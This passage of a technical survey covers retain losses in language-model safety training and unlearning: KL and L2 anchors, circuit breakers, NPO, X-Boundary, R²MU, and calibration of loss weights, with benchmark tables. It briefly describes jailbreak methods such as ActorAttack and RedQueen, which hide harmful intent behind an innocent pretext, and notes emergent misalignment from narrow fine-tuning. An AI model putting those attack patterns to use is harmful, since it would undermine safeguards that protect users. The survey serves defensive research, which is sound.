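$$L_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p_0}(d\cdot w_v)$$

For small changes in the token scores, the KL term is approximately half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its old probability. Drift that raises all scores equally therefore adds no penalty, and drift that affects only very unlikely tokens adds almost none. An L2 anchor penalizes drift in all directions equally, including those that have no effect on the answer.

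A KL term lets the hidden states below the final layer change as long as they lead to the same output. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that models can differ internally even when their outputs nearly match. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same size on English alone. They then used KL to train the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until the divergence was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model that had been trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

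That experiment concerns text the model should forget, where leftover knowledge is a security problem. For benign text, users lose nothing if the model produces the same answer through different internal states. Changes to those states matter more for prompts outside the retain set, where they can change the outputs, and for any monitor that reads the hidden states.

### An anchor and a KL term together

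RepBend, by Yousefpour and colleagues, combines an L2 anchor with a KL term. Its loss has four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d_s\rVert_2 - \alpha\lVert d_u\rVert_2 - \beta\,C_u + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\Vert\,p)$$

Here d_s is the drift of the hidden states on safe text, and d_u is the drift on harmful text. The first term anchors the hidden states on safe text, and the second rewards drift on harmful text. C_u is the average cosine similarity between the trained model's hidden states on different harmful prompts. Raising it encourages one consistent, refusal-like response rather than random ones. The KL term keeps the output on safe text close to the original model's output.

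Both retain terms use the same safe text, which includes harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with answers. They therefore protect both refusals and benign ability. In the main experiments, the anchor covered all layers, while harmful drift was counted only from layer 20 up.

Yousefpour and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, after trying 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for each. They also searched over batch sizes, learning rates, numbers of steps and layers, using sixteen GPUs for 60 hours. They warn that the method is sometimes sensitive to these choices, especially the loss weights, and don't claim to have found the best values.

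In their appendix, they vary the weights one at a time on Llama-3-8B, with several random settings of the other hyperparameters. With γ = 0, the model did badly on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, even though the anchor was still active. A large γ raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, so they recommend a small γ above zero. Values of α between 0.25 and 0.5 balanced safety and usability well. Removing the cosine term made the model much less safe, but any β above zero worked about equally well.

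In RepBend, a KL term does add something to the L2 anchor. But the anchor's weight stayed at one half in all of these experiments, so they don't show whether RepBend would do as well with KL as its only retain term, which would be simpler to tune.

### Unlearning with and without a retain term

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an unlearning method that works only on outputs. For a harmful answer y to a prompt x, its loss is

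$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{b}\right)$$

where b is a constant. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) shows that its gradient equals that of ordinary gradient ascent on the harmful answer multiplied by 2p^b/(p^b + p₀^b). This factor is 1 at the start and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely, so the pressure fades where gradient ascent would keep pushing.

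Yousefpour and colleagues ran NPO twice, once with only harmful text and once with an added retain set and a KL term computed on that set. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, the percentage of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered, and scores on XSTest and MT-Bench. Lower is better for HarmBench, and higher is better for the rest.

| Model | HarmBench ASR (%) | Benign WildJailbreak (%) | XSTest (%) | MT-Bench |
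|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.9 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 7.72 |
| NPO alone | 5.6 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 4.67 |
| NPO with retain set and KL | under 1 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 7.31 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 22.2 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 7.84 |
| NPO alone | 11.3 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 7.71 |
| NPO with retain set and KL | 2.2 | 43.2 | 74.5 | 7.79 |

NPO alone damaged Mistral's conversational ability, and adding the retain term restored it. MMLU accuracy barely reflected this change, at 59.1% without the term and 59.6% with it. On Llama-3, NPO alone did little harm to conversation, and adding the retain term reduced compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts by almost 33 points. XSTest scores fell on both models with the term.

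The model refused more and the attack success rate fell, although a retain term should cause neither. One possible explanation is that the retain set contained refusals of harmful prompts, and preserving these made refusal more likely in general. The comparison changes both the text and the loss, so it can't separate the effect of KL from that of the retain set. It does show that a KL term can preserve fluency while over-refusal gets worse.

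### Comparing the types of regulariser

Most papers use a single retain loss, but a few have compared several. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tested cross-entropy, KL and RMU's hidden-state distance alongside NPO. It estimated how a step on each loss would affect performance on retained data by taking the dot product of the loss's gradient and the gradient of that performance. Cross-entropy and KL both helped, KL more strongly, while the effect of the hidden-state distance was unstable. The paper recommends KL as the default. However, it compared the losses using gradients during training, not the performance of the finished models, and NPO acts on outputs, which may favour an output-level retain loss.

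Shkabrii and colleagues provide a counterexample with PINT, an unlearning method that makes final-layer states independent of the tokens to forget. Its only retain loss is the mean squared distance between trained and frozen states at that same layer. They tuned seven methods with about 2,400 settings in total and scored each by the area under its curve of utility against forgetting. PINT averaged 0.95, and none of the others exceeded 0.90, including NPO, whose retain loss could be either cross-entropy or KL on some benchmarks. The methods also had different forget losses, so we can't use the result to rank the retain losses, but it shows that a hidden-state anchor can work well directly below the output.

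The most detailed comparison concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They added a KL term, a squared L2 distance term at every fifth layer, or benign training examples. Adding benign examples amounts to a cross-entropy retain term whose weight depends on their share of the data.

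The table averages their results over the four datasets. General misalignment and incoherence are measured on open-ended questions outside the training domain. The last column gives the share of harmful answers inside that domain, where a high value means the model learned what the fine-tuning data taught.

| Addition to the training | General misalignment (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Harmful answers in the domain (%) |
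|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL term, weight 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Hidden-state L2, weight 1.0 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| 5% benign data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| 5% benign prompts, the model's own answers | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |
| 5% selected benign data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Adding a KL term kept the model closest to the original, but it learned much less of the task. In a synthetic arithmetic test whose training data swapped the meanings of plus and times, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, while fine-tuning with KL stayed at 0%. But on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, KL slightly improved the result, from 41.6% to 44.6%. The effect also depends on the weight. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy fell from 91% without KL to 88%, 78% and 61% with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0.

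The L2 penalty made almost no difference on any measure, at any weight from 0.01 to 1.0. The model learned the swapped arithmetic as well as it did without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty was too weak to matter, rather than that L2 anchors don't work. The paper defines the penalty as a squared norm over all tokens and the chosen layers, which should be strong at a weight of 1.0, so the code may have averaged over dimensions instead.

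The results for benign data match the gradient calculation for cross-entropy. Incoherence grew with the share of added data when the answers came from the benign dataset, reaching 33% for the legal data at a 20% share, but not when the answers were the model's own. The contrast was sharper in Qwen2.5-32B, where a 5% share gave 7.4% incoherent answers with the dataset's text and 1.8% with the model's own. Most of these figures come from single runs. The best overall result came from dropping refusals and selecting examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does.

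Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL and L2 penalties on the same harmful data that the model was learning from, so each penalty directly opposed the task. In representation-control training, the retain loss applies to separate, benign text, where there is usually nothing new to learn. KL's resistance to any change is then mostly an advantage, except on prompts where the developer wants the model to become more helpful.

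### Limiting the change to a few tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out the retain loss and restricts which probabilities the safety loss can act on. It uses on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's probabilities for them. The teacher is the original model with a refusal direction added to its hidden states, which makes it refuse every request, including harmless ones.

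To find the relevant tokens, they had the teacher refuse 160 harmless prompts and compared its probabilities with the original model's at each position. The tokens whose probability had risen most got a vote, and the 50 with the most votes became the safety tokens, S. The student then wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts and trained on a reverse KL that covers only S:

$$L = \sum_{v\in S} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

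This partial sum is not a true divergence. Each term is lowest when p(v) is the teacher's probability divided by e, or about 37% of it, so the loss pulls the student only part of the way towards the teacher's refusals. The loss sets no target for other tokens, although their probabilities must fall when those of the safety tokens rise.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate over seven safety benchmarks fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score over five ability benchmarks went from 68.9 to 69.2. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. The small effect on ability is notable because the method used no benign training data. But the starting attack success rates were already low, and none of the twelve benchmarks directly tests over-refusal, the most likely damage from a teacher that refuses everything.

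## Choosing the text on which the retain loss is computed

A retain loss directly protects only the abilities the model uses to process the retain text. Other abilities survive to the extent that they rely on the same internal features.

The algebra of a single linear layer shows why. Training adds an update ΔW to the layer's weights, so an input x that used to give Wx now gives Wx + ΔWx. The average squared drift over N retain inputs is

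$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \Delta W x_i\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\lVert \Delta W v_k\rVert^2$$

The v_k are orthogonal directions in the layer's input space, and λ_k is the mean square of the retain inputs' components along v_k. The retain loss penalises changes to what the layer does with v_k in proportion to λ_k, so when λ_k is small, the safety loss can make such changes while barely raising the retain loss. If a direction has λ = 1 in mathematical proofs but 0.01 in casual chat, a retain set of chat penalises damage to that direction at a hundredth of the rate that a retain set of proofs would.

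Most retain sets combine general text with one or more specific kinds of text: refusals of harmful requests, boundary-safe prompts (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) and samples of specialised skills.

### General text

For chat models, the general part is usually ordinary conversation. Zou and colleagues used UltraChat, a collection of instructional dialogues. Unlearning papers often use WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles.

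The amount of general text seems to matter little. *RA²* compared retain sets of 500, 250, 100, 50 and 25 WikiText examples, repeating the smaller sets so that every run processed the same number of examples. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25. The lowest score, 52.9%, came from the set of 250, so the differences look more like noise between runs than an effect of size. But MMLU is a broad test, and a set of 25 examples could still fail to preserve some abilities without MMLU detecting the loss.

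When a model has to handle other kinds of input, the retain set should include them. Zou and colleagues added harmless image conversations for a model that reads images, and harmless function calls for an agent that acts by calling software functions. When an attacker forced the agent to begin with a function call, its compliance with harmful requests was 82% before training and 14% after. Its score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0. Zou and colleagues didn't train an agent without the added examples, so the contribution of those examples is unknown.

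### Refusals of harmful requests

General chat rarely contains refusals, so a retain loss computed only on chat may not preserve a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. Zou and colleagues therefore added refusals to the retain set for Llama-3-8B. They also tested training without them, measuring the attack success rate averaged over six attacks.

| Retain set for Llama-3-8B | Average ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
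|---|---|---|
| Without refusals | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| With refusals | 2.5 | 8.0 |

The original model scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, so the refusals preserved conversational quality, but they also made the model slightly easier to attack. Because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, part of the 0.3-point difference may be noise.

Robustness was probably lost because the two losses conflict. Later tokens don't affect earlier hidden states, so the states on a harmful request are identical whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. Zou and colleagues applied the safety loss to the request as well as the answer. If the retain set contains similar requests followed by refusals, and the anchor covers all their tokens, it penalizes changes to the same states that the safety loss is meant to rotate.

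If the retain set includes refusals of harmful requests, the model can still process such a request normally and begin a refusal. If an attack prevents the refusal, the disruption has to start during the harmful answer. Without refusals in the retain set, little opposes the safety loss on the request, so the model can break down before it writes anything useful. This makes the model harder to attack, but people who make a harmful request may get gibberish instead of a clear refusal.

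Changing the harmful set can reduce the conflict. Zou and colleagues deleted the request from some harmful examples and kept only the answer, which also bypasses the model's tendency to refuse. This lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%, while the MT-Bench score went from 8.1 to 8.0. They used neither technique for Mistral-7B because that model had no refusal training to preserve.

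### Boundary-safe prompts

Refusals in the retain set preserve the model's response to harmful requests, but they don't teach it to distinguish those requests from harmless ones that resemble them. For example, "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" is a reasonable question, but it uses many of the same words as a request for a meth recipe. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied such prompts in *X-Boundary* while extending circuit breakers to multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over a conversation.

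They started with the single-turn harmful data of Zou and colleagues and added one component at a time. ActorAttack, one of their three multi-turn attacks, approaches a harmful goal through questions about people and things connected with it. The table shows the percentages for ActorAttack's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B and the over-refusal rate on four sets of harmless prompts.

| Training | ActorAttack ASR | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
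|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Single-turn harmful data | 63.0 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| + multi-turn harmful data | 15.5 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| + boundary-safe data | 15.5 | 18.0 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| + separation loss | 17.5 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

The multi-turn data made the model much harder to attack but increased over-refusal on OR-Bench fivefold. MMLU accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 74.3% throughout, so capability benchmarks alone would not have revealed the increase in over-refusal.

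Adding boundary-safe data to the retain set brought over-refusal on OR-Bench back down to 6.3%. But the prompts in that data came from the same source as the OR-Bench test, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. The data made little difference on XSTest and OKTest, which use handwritten prompts. Lu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between synthetic and handwritten prompts.

The gap between the tests was smaller on other models. On Llama-3-8B, the boundary-safe data lowered over-refusal from 23.6% to 14.0% on XSTest and from 27.7% to 18.0% on OKTest. This may be partly because Lu, Liu and colleagues chose 500 boundary-safe examples for Llama-3 and only 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, based on a search on validation data.

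### The separation loss

The last row of the table adds a loss that pushes harmful and boundary-safe hidden states apart. Circuit-breaker training with refusals in the retain set tends to move harmful states towards refusal states, so Lu, Liu and colleagues use refusals to stand in for the harmful side:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_i^{\text{ref}}),\,h_0(x_i^{\text{b}}))\big)$$

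Here x_i^ref is a harmful request with a refusal, x_i^b is a boundary-safe prompt with a helpful answer, and N is the number of such pairs. This loss has the same form, weight and schedule as the RR loss. The frozen model produces the boundary-safe state, so the gradient moves only the refusal state, towards a right angle with the boundary-safe state. This partly opposes the retain loss, which keeps refusal states close to their original values.

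The loss lowered over-refusal on XSTest, OKTest and PHTest by an average of 9.75 percentage points beyond what the boundary-safe data achieved, but raised ActorAttack's success rate by two points. Like the extra benign term in the triplet loss, it hardly changed MMLU and GSM8K scores, and its benefit appears only on prompts near the boundary.

Adding more boundary-safe data is not a good substitute for the separation loss. As Lu, Liu and colleagues increased the amount of this data, over-refusal generally fell but the success rate of multi-turn attacks rose. With 500 examples and no separation loss, training hardly made the model safer.

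The linear layer helps explain this. Suppose a harmful input and a boundary-safe input have equal length and a cosine of 0.95 between them. If the retain loss stops the update from affecting the boundary-safe input, the update can act only on the part of the harmful input that is perpendicular to the boundary-safe one. That part has 31% of the input's length, so moving the harmful state as far as without this constraint takes an update about three times as large. Retain text that more closely resembles harmful text therefore protects both boundary-safe and harmful inputs more strongly from the update.

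The limit differs between models. On Llama-3, boundary-safe data without the separation loss left ActorAttack's success rate at 15.0%, even though 500 was the chosen amount for that model. On Mistral-7B, the data raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and adding the separation loss lowered it to 13.5%. The RedQueen attack hides harmful intent behind a claim to be preventing harm, so its prompts probably look much like boundary-safe ones. Anyone who adds boundary-safe data should therefore rerun several attacks, including some with an innocent pretext.

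### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that RMU removed hazardous knowledge from such a model's answers more reliably than from its traces. After RMU, 19.7% of an 8-billion-parameter model's traces still contained information relevant to the hazardous question.

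Wang and colleagues' method, R²MU, adds two terms to RMU. The first takes reasoning traces that the model writes about hazardous text and pushes their hidden states towards RMU's random vector. The second is a squared L2 anchor on harmless traces from LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with long worked solutions. R²MU also keeps RMU's usual retain loss on other text. They tested the method with and without the LIMO term on two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. MATH-500 is a mathematics test, and all figures are percentages.

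| Version | Leaking traces, 8B | MATH-500, 8B | MMLU, 8B | MATH-500, 14B | MMLU, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 86.4 | 46.0 | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without LIMO | 1.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 26.2 | 68.2 |
| R²MU with LIMO | 1.0 | 84.2 | 46.4 | 91.0 | 68.4 |

Without LIMO, the 8B model solved none of the problems, though its MMLU score was within a point of the full method's. The ordinary retain text therefore protected what MMLU measures about as well as the full method did, but it didn't protect long reasoning. Adding LIMO restored reasoning almost completely, but the loss on MMLU remained. The mathematical traces also protected reasoning in another field. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 38.9% before training and 40.4% after.

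R²MU needs LIMO largely because of its own safety loss, which disrupts hidden states on reasoning traces. Without harmless traces in the retain set, nothing in the objective distinguishes hazardous reasoning from reasoning in general. Plain RMU, which has no loss term for reasoning traces, preserved the 8B model's mathematical ability but lowered the 14B model's math score by 21 points.

Wang and colleagues also trained R²MU on STAR-1, a dataset of safety prompts with reasoning traces, to make the models refuse harmful requests more often. The average share of safe responses on three tests rose from 51.7% to 84.0% for the 8B model and from 60.1% to 85.8% for the 14B model. Average accuracy on three reasoning tests rose from 52.7% to 53.9% for the 8B model and fell from 65.7% to 64.8% for the 14B model.

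### Specialist models

Specialist training often weakens a model's refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, developed SafeReAct to restore them without losing the specialist skill. They first prune the neurons most involved in that skill, which makes the model refuse harmful requests more often. They then train the full model to match the pruned model's hidden states on harmful prompts. An L2 retain loss on specialist text preserves the skill, and the two losses are weighted according to the circuit-breaker schedule.

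For reasoning models, the retain set was LIMO, which has about 1,000 samples. For a medical model, it came from UltraMedical, the dataset used to specialize the model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and the accuracy on a test of each model's specialized skill.

| Model | Retain text | Harmful answers, before → after | Skill test | Accuracy, before → after |
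|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama-8B | LIMO | 33 → 0 | MATH-500 | 81 → 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen-7B | LIMO | 45 → 1 | MATH-500 | 83 → 81 |
| OpenThinker-7B | LIMO | 43 → 0 | MATH-500 | 78 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen-14B | LIMO | 23 → 0 | MATH-500 | 85 → 84 |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | UltraMedical | 66 → 6 | MedQA | 77 → 74 |

Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose by at most two percentage points on the models that Li, Si and colleagues checked.

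The drops in skill were small, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the retain text. Circuit breakers, which appear to have used their own standard data, lowered the GSM8K scores of OpenThinker-7B and the 14B model by eight points each, while SafeReAct lowered them by two and zero points, but the two methods also used different safety losses. The tests also cover little beyond the retained skill. The reasoning models kept their mathematical ability with a mathematical retain set, and the medical model kept its medical ability with a medical one, but Li, Si and colleagues didn't report whether the medical model could still write code.

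A reasoning model doesn't always need reasoning traces in its retain set. X-Boundary's retain set consisted of UltraChat, boundary-safe prompts and refusals. On DeepSeek-R1 Llama-8B, X-Boundary training left accuracy at 50% on both AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, while the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 55.4% to 13.3%. But the average length of the model's AIME solutions fell from 15,672 tokens to 13,311. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so accuracy alone could miss a moderate loss of ability. Including some traces still makes sense, since they are easy to collect and R²MU shows how badly reasoning can fail without them.

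### Checking for gaps before training

A trainer can find many gaps before starting a full run. The checks below combine ideas from several papers with the algebra above. They have no established passing thresholds, so they are most useful for ranking categories of benign text by risk.

1. **List the skills and formats to keep.** Label the retain examples by subject, language, format and number of turns, then label the harmful examples in the same way. Every format in the harmful set needs harmless examples too. R²MU without LIMO would have failed this check, because its safety loss covered reasoning traces and its retain loss did not.

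2. **Cover topics at several distances from the harmful ones.** *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds its retain set from general text and from harmless text close to the forgotten topic, such as ordinary academic papers when the target is hazardous science. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a finer scale, with questions that range from the target itself to distant subjects, and others that resemble the forget questions only in wording or syntax. This revealed over-forgetting that an earlier evaluation had missed, partly because that evaluation tested retention on its own training questions.

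3. **Look for shared words.** Extract the most distinctive words from the harmful set and write harmless prompts that use them. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines "retain-robustness" as the ability to handle harmless queries that happen to contain such words, even when their subject is unrelated to the forgotten one.

4. **Compare hidden states in the frozen model.** Collect a few dozen prompts for each category of benign use and run them through the model, along with the retain and harmful sets. At the layer where the safety loss acts, subtract the overall mean from every hidden state, then find each prompt's nearest neighbour. If a category's neighbours are mostly harmful examples, it needs more retain text, and perhaps a separation loss.

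5. **Run the safety loss alone for a few steps.** Measure the drift in each category, then discard the model. The categories that move most are the ones that most need protection. Gradients offer a finer measure. *GUARD* (2025) scores each forget example by the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient on the retain set. A trainer can adapt this by comparing the gradient of the safety loss with the cross-entropy gradient of each benign category. A negative product means that the next safety step will tend to make the model worse at that category. With the RR loss, the comparison should come after the first few steps, once its gradient is no longer zero.

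6. **Leave out one category at a time.** *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) kept only language science or only social science in the retain set and tested the model on the other. Short runs of this kind show whether protection carries over from one subject to another. If a skill collapses when its own examples are missing, similar skills that the retain set doesn't cover are probably also at risk.

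7. **Take the test prompts from a different source.** X-Boundary's boundary-safe data worked much better on the benchmark it came from than on handwritten prompts. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their retain set, so XSTest can't serve as an independent test of over-refusal for models trained on that data. Before training starts, set aside at least one test for each category whose prompts have no common origin with the retain set.

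## Setting fixed weights for the two losses

The simplest way to balance the two losses is to give each a constant weight. With an optimiser such as Adam, only the ratio of the weights matters much, so many trainers set the safety weight to 1 and search for the retain weight. Published retain weights for closely related methods range from 1 to 1,200, partly because the methods' losses have different scales.

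### Loss values and gradients

The RR loss lies between 0 and 1, while a distance between hidden states can be in the tens. But the loss values in a training log are a poor guide to the balance, since the updates depend on the gradients. If θ is the angle between a hidden state h and its old value h₀, the gradient of their cosine with respect to h has length

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial \cos\theta}{\partial h}\right\rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

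For a hidden state of length 50 that has turned by 45 degrees, the gradient of the RR loss has length 0.014. If the anchor is the norm of the drift, its gradient has length 1. With equal weights, the anchor's gradient on a benign token is then about 70 times as large as the RR loss's gradient on a harmful one. The balance also depends on the layer, because hidden states are longer in later layers, which shrinks the gradient of the RR loss but not that of the anchor.

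Averaging over dimensions matters most when the two losses have different forms. In RMU, both are squared distances, so dividing both by the number of dimensions doesn't change their ratio. Shkabrii and colleagues include this division in RMU's loss and Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) omit it in *Beyond forgetting*, but a given retain weight sets the same balance between the losses in both formulas. In PINT, only the retain loss is a squared distance, so omitting the division would change that balance.

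Dang and colleagues also show that the best weight depends on the type of retain loss. They tuned several unlearning methods with either a KL term or the squared difference between log-probabilities, using one retain weight for biology and one for cybersecurity. For NPO on Zephyr-7B, the best weights were 50 and 50 with KL, but 5 and 20 with the squared difference. KL needed the larger weights in most cases, but for a variant of DPO on Mistral-7B, the best weights were 10 and 5 with KL and 20 and 20 with the squared difference.

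### Calibrating the retain weight from gradient norms

A short trial run gives a better starting point than a weight copied from a paper. The trainer runs perhaps 20 steps with a provisional retain weight, so that the benign hidden states drift enough to give the retain loss a nonzero gradient. The trainer then computes the gradient of each unweighted loss over all the trainable weights, averages it over several batches, and compares the lengths of the two averaged gradients.

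Suppose the model uses the RR loss with a plain norm anchor, and the gradients have these lengths:

- RR loss: 0.02
- anchor: 0.5

The weighted gradients of the two losses are equal in size when the retain weight is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The log at this point might show an RR loss of 0.7 and a retain loss of 0.5, and someone comparing only those values could wrongly conclude that equal weights are about right.

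If the anchor is instead a mean squared error over 4,096 dimensions, and every benign token has drifted by 0.5, the gradient for each token falls from 1 to 2 × 0.5/4,096, which is 4,096 times smaller. To keep the same balance at this step, the weight has to rise from 0.04 to 0.04 × 4,096, or about 164.

The balance changes later in training because only the squared loss has a gradient that grows with the drift. The calibrated weight for a squared loss therefore depends on when the trainer takes the measurement. Measuring after two or three steps, when the drift is tiny, gives a weight that is much too large.

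Weights that give the two losses gradients of equal norm are a sensible centre for a search, but no theory requires the norms to be equal. The norms also don't show whether the gradients conflict. If the gradients are orthogonal, a step along the safety gradient doesn't raise the retain loss to first order, whatever the weight.

### RMU's retain weight

RMU's retain loss is the squared distance between the trained and frozen hidden states at the layer where the safety loss acts. Li and colleagues gave it a weight of 1,200 on Zephyr-7B, with a target vector of length c = 6.5. The weight has to be large because a harmful state starts several units from its target, while a benign state should hardly move.

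The gradients for one harmful and one benign token are equal when the retain weight times the benign drift equals the harmful state's distance from its target. If that distance is about c = 6.5, a retain weight of 1,200 balances the gradients at a drift of 6.5/1,200, or about 0.005.

Other researchers chose very different values. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of applying editing, compression and unlearning to the same model in sequence. For RMU on Llama-3-8B, they tried retain weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and selected 1,000. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used RMU on Zephyr-7B to remove knowledge of some MMLU subjects, with a retain weight of 16 and a safety weight of 2. To remove the dates of world events, they used a retain weight of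 1 and a safety weight of 0.25.

Dang and colleagues tested RAd, a method related to RMU. Its target is the old hidden state plus c times a vector for a concept such as truthfulness. The table compares these choices. Its last column divides c by the weight ratio, which gives the approximate drift at which the two gradients balance.

| Work | Model | Retain weight ÷ safety weight | c | Balancing drift |
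|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 1,200 | 6.5 | 0.005 |
| Qian and colleagues, MMLU subjects | Zephyr-7B | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Qian and colleagues, dates | Zephyr-7B | 4 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Dang and colleagues, RAd | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 1,200 | 14–24 | 0.012–0.020 |
| Dang and colleagues, RAd | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 50–60 | 50–60 |

The first three rows concern the same model, yet their balancing drifts differ by a factor of up to about 700. All three settings worked by the usual measures. For example, Qian and colleagues' model still scored 58% on MMLU after they removed the dates, the same as before. They don't state how they averaged the two losses, and their forget texts differed from those in the other two rows, so the table can't show whether RMU works across such a wide range of weights on one task.

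The same weight can constrain a model differently depending on how the loss is computed. Dang and colleagues average the hidden states over all the tokens of a text before they compute either loss, so their retain loss penalises only the average drift. If 500 tokens drift equally far in unrelated directions, the squared length of the average drift is about 1/500 of the average squared drift. A weight of 1,200 then restrains individual tokens much less than it would in a loss computed token by token.

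The low weight for Qwen2.5-7B gave poor results. With concept vectors for mathematical reasoning, its MMLU accuracy fell from 71.8% to 62.8% and 58.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions fell only from 64.4% to about 42%. On Zephyr-7B, where the weight was 1,200, MMLU accuracy fell by less than four points and accuracy on hazardous questions fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. Dang and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout their search, and Qwen2.5-7B may have needed a different one.

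### Too little weight and too much

Kolbeinsson and colleagues report that most combinations in their search either left the model unaffected or badly reduced its general ability. Their grid also varied the layer and the length of training, and they give no scores for individual weights, so the retain weight may not be the only cause of these failures. The weights they tried were a factor of ten apart, so the search could easily have missed a narrow range of good values. Still, a simple calculation shows why both failures occur.

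Suppose a change to the model's weights can move a harmful state 10 units to its target, and that it moves benign states ρ times as far. If training makes only part of the change, so that the harmful state moves by s, the objective with retain weight α is

$$(10 - s)^2 + \alpha\,\rho^2 s^2$$

The total loss is lowest at s = 10/(1 + αρ²). The harmful state moves almost all the way when α is far below 1/ρ², and benign states move with it, while almost nothing moves when α is far above 1/ρ².

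A single change like this offers no good compromise, because the benign drift is always ρ times the harmful movement. A retain loss helps when the model can change in several ways that affect benign text to different degrees. The next table combines two perpendicular changes of 10 units each, for a full distance of 14.1. The ρ values are 0.5 and 0.02 in the separable case, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the entangled case.

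| Retain weight | Separable: harmful movement | Separable: benign drift | Entangled: harmful movement | Entangled: benign drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

In the separable case, a weight of 100 blocks nearly all of the change that benign text shares and allows nearly all of the change specific to harmful text. In the entangled case, benign states always move at least a third as far as harmful ones, so raising the weight only reduces both movements. The useful range of weights lies roughly between 1/ρ² for the shared change and 1/ρ² for the specific one. This range therefore depends on the model, the layer and the retain text, which is one reason a weight that works in one setting can fail in another.

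Shkabrii and colleagues tested a strongly entangled case with data about 1,024 fictitious people. The model had to forget the occupations of 256 of them but remember what they had studied at university. RMU reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance, but it also reduced accuracy on university subjects from 99% to 19%, even after tuning over layers and hyperparameters. PINT kept accuracy on university subjects at 97%. When no retain weight gives an acceptable result, the safety loss or the retain text has to change.

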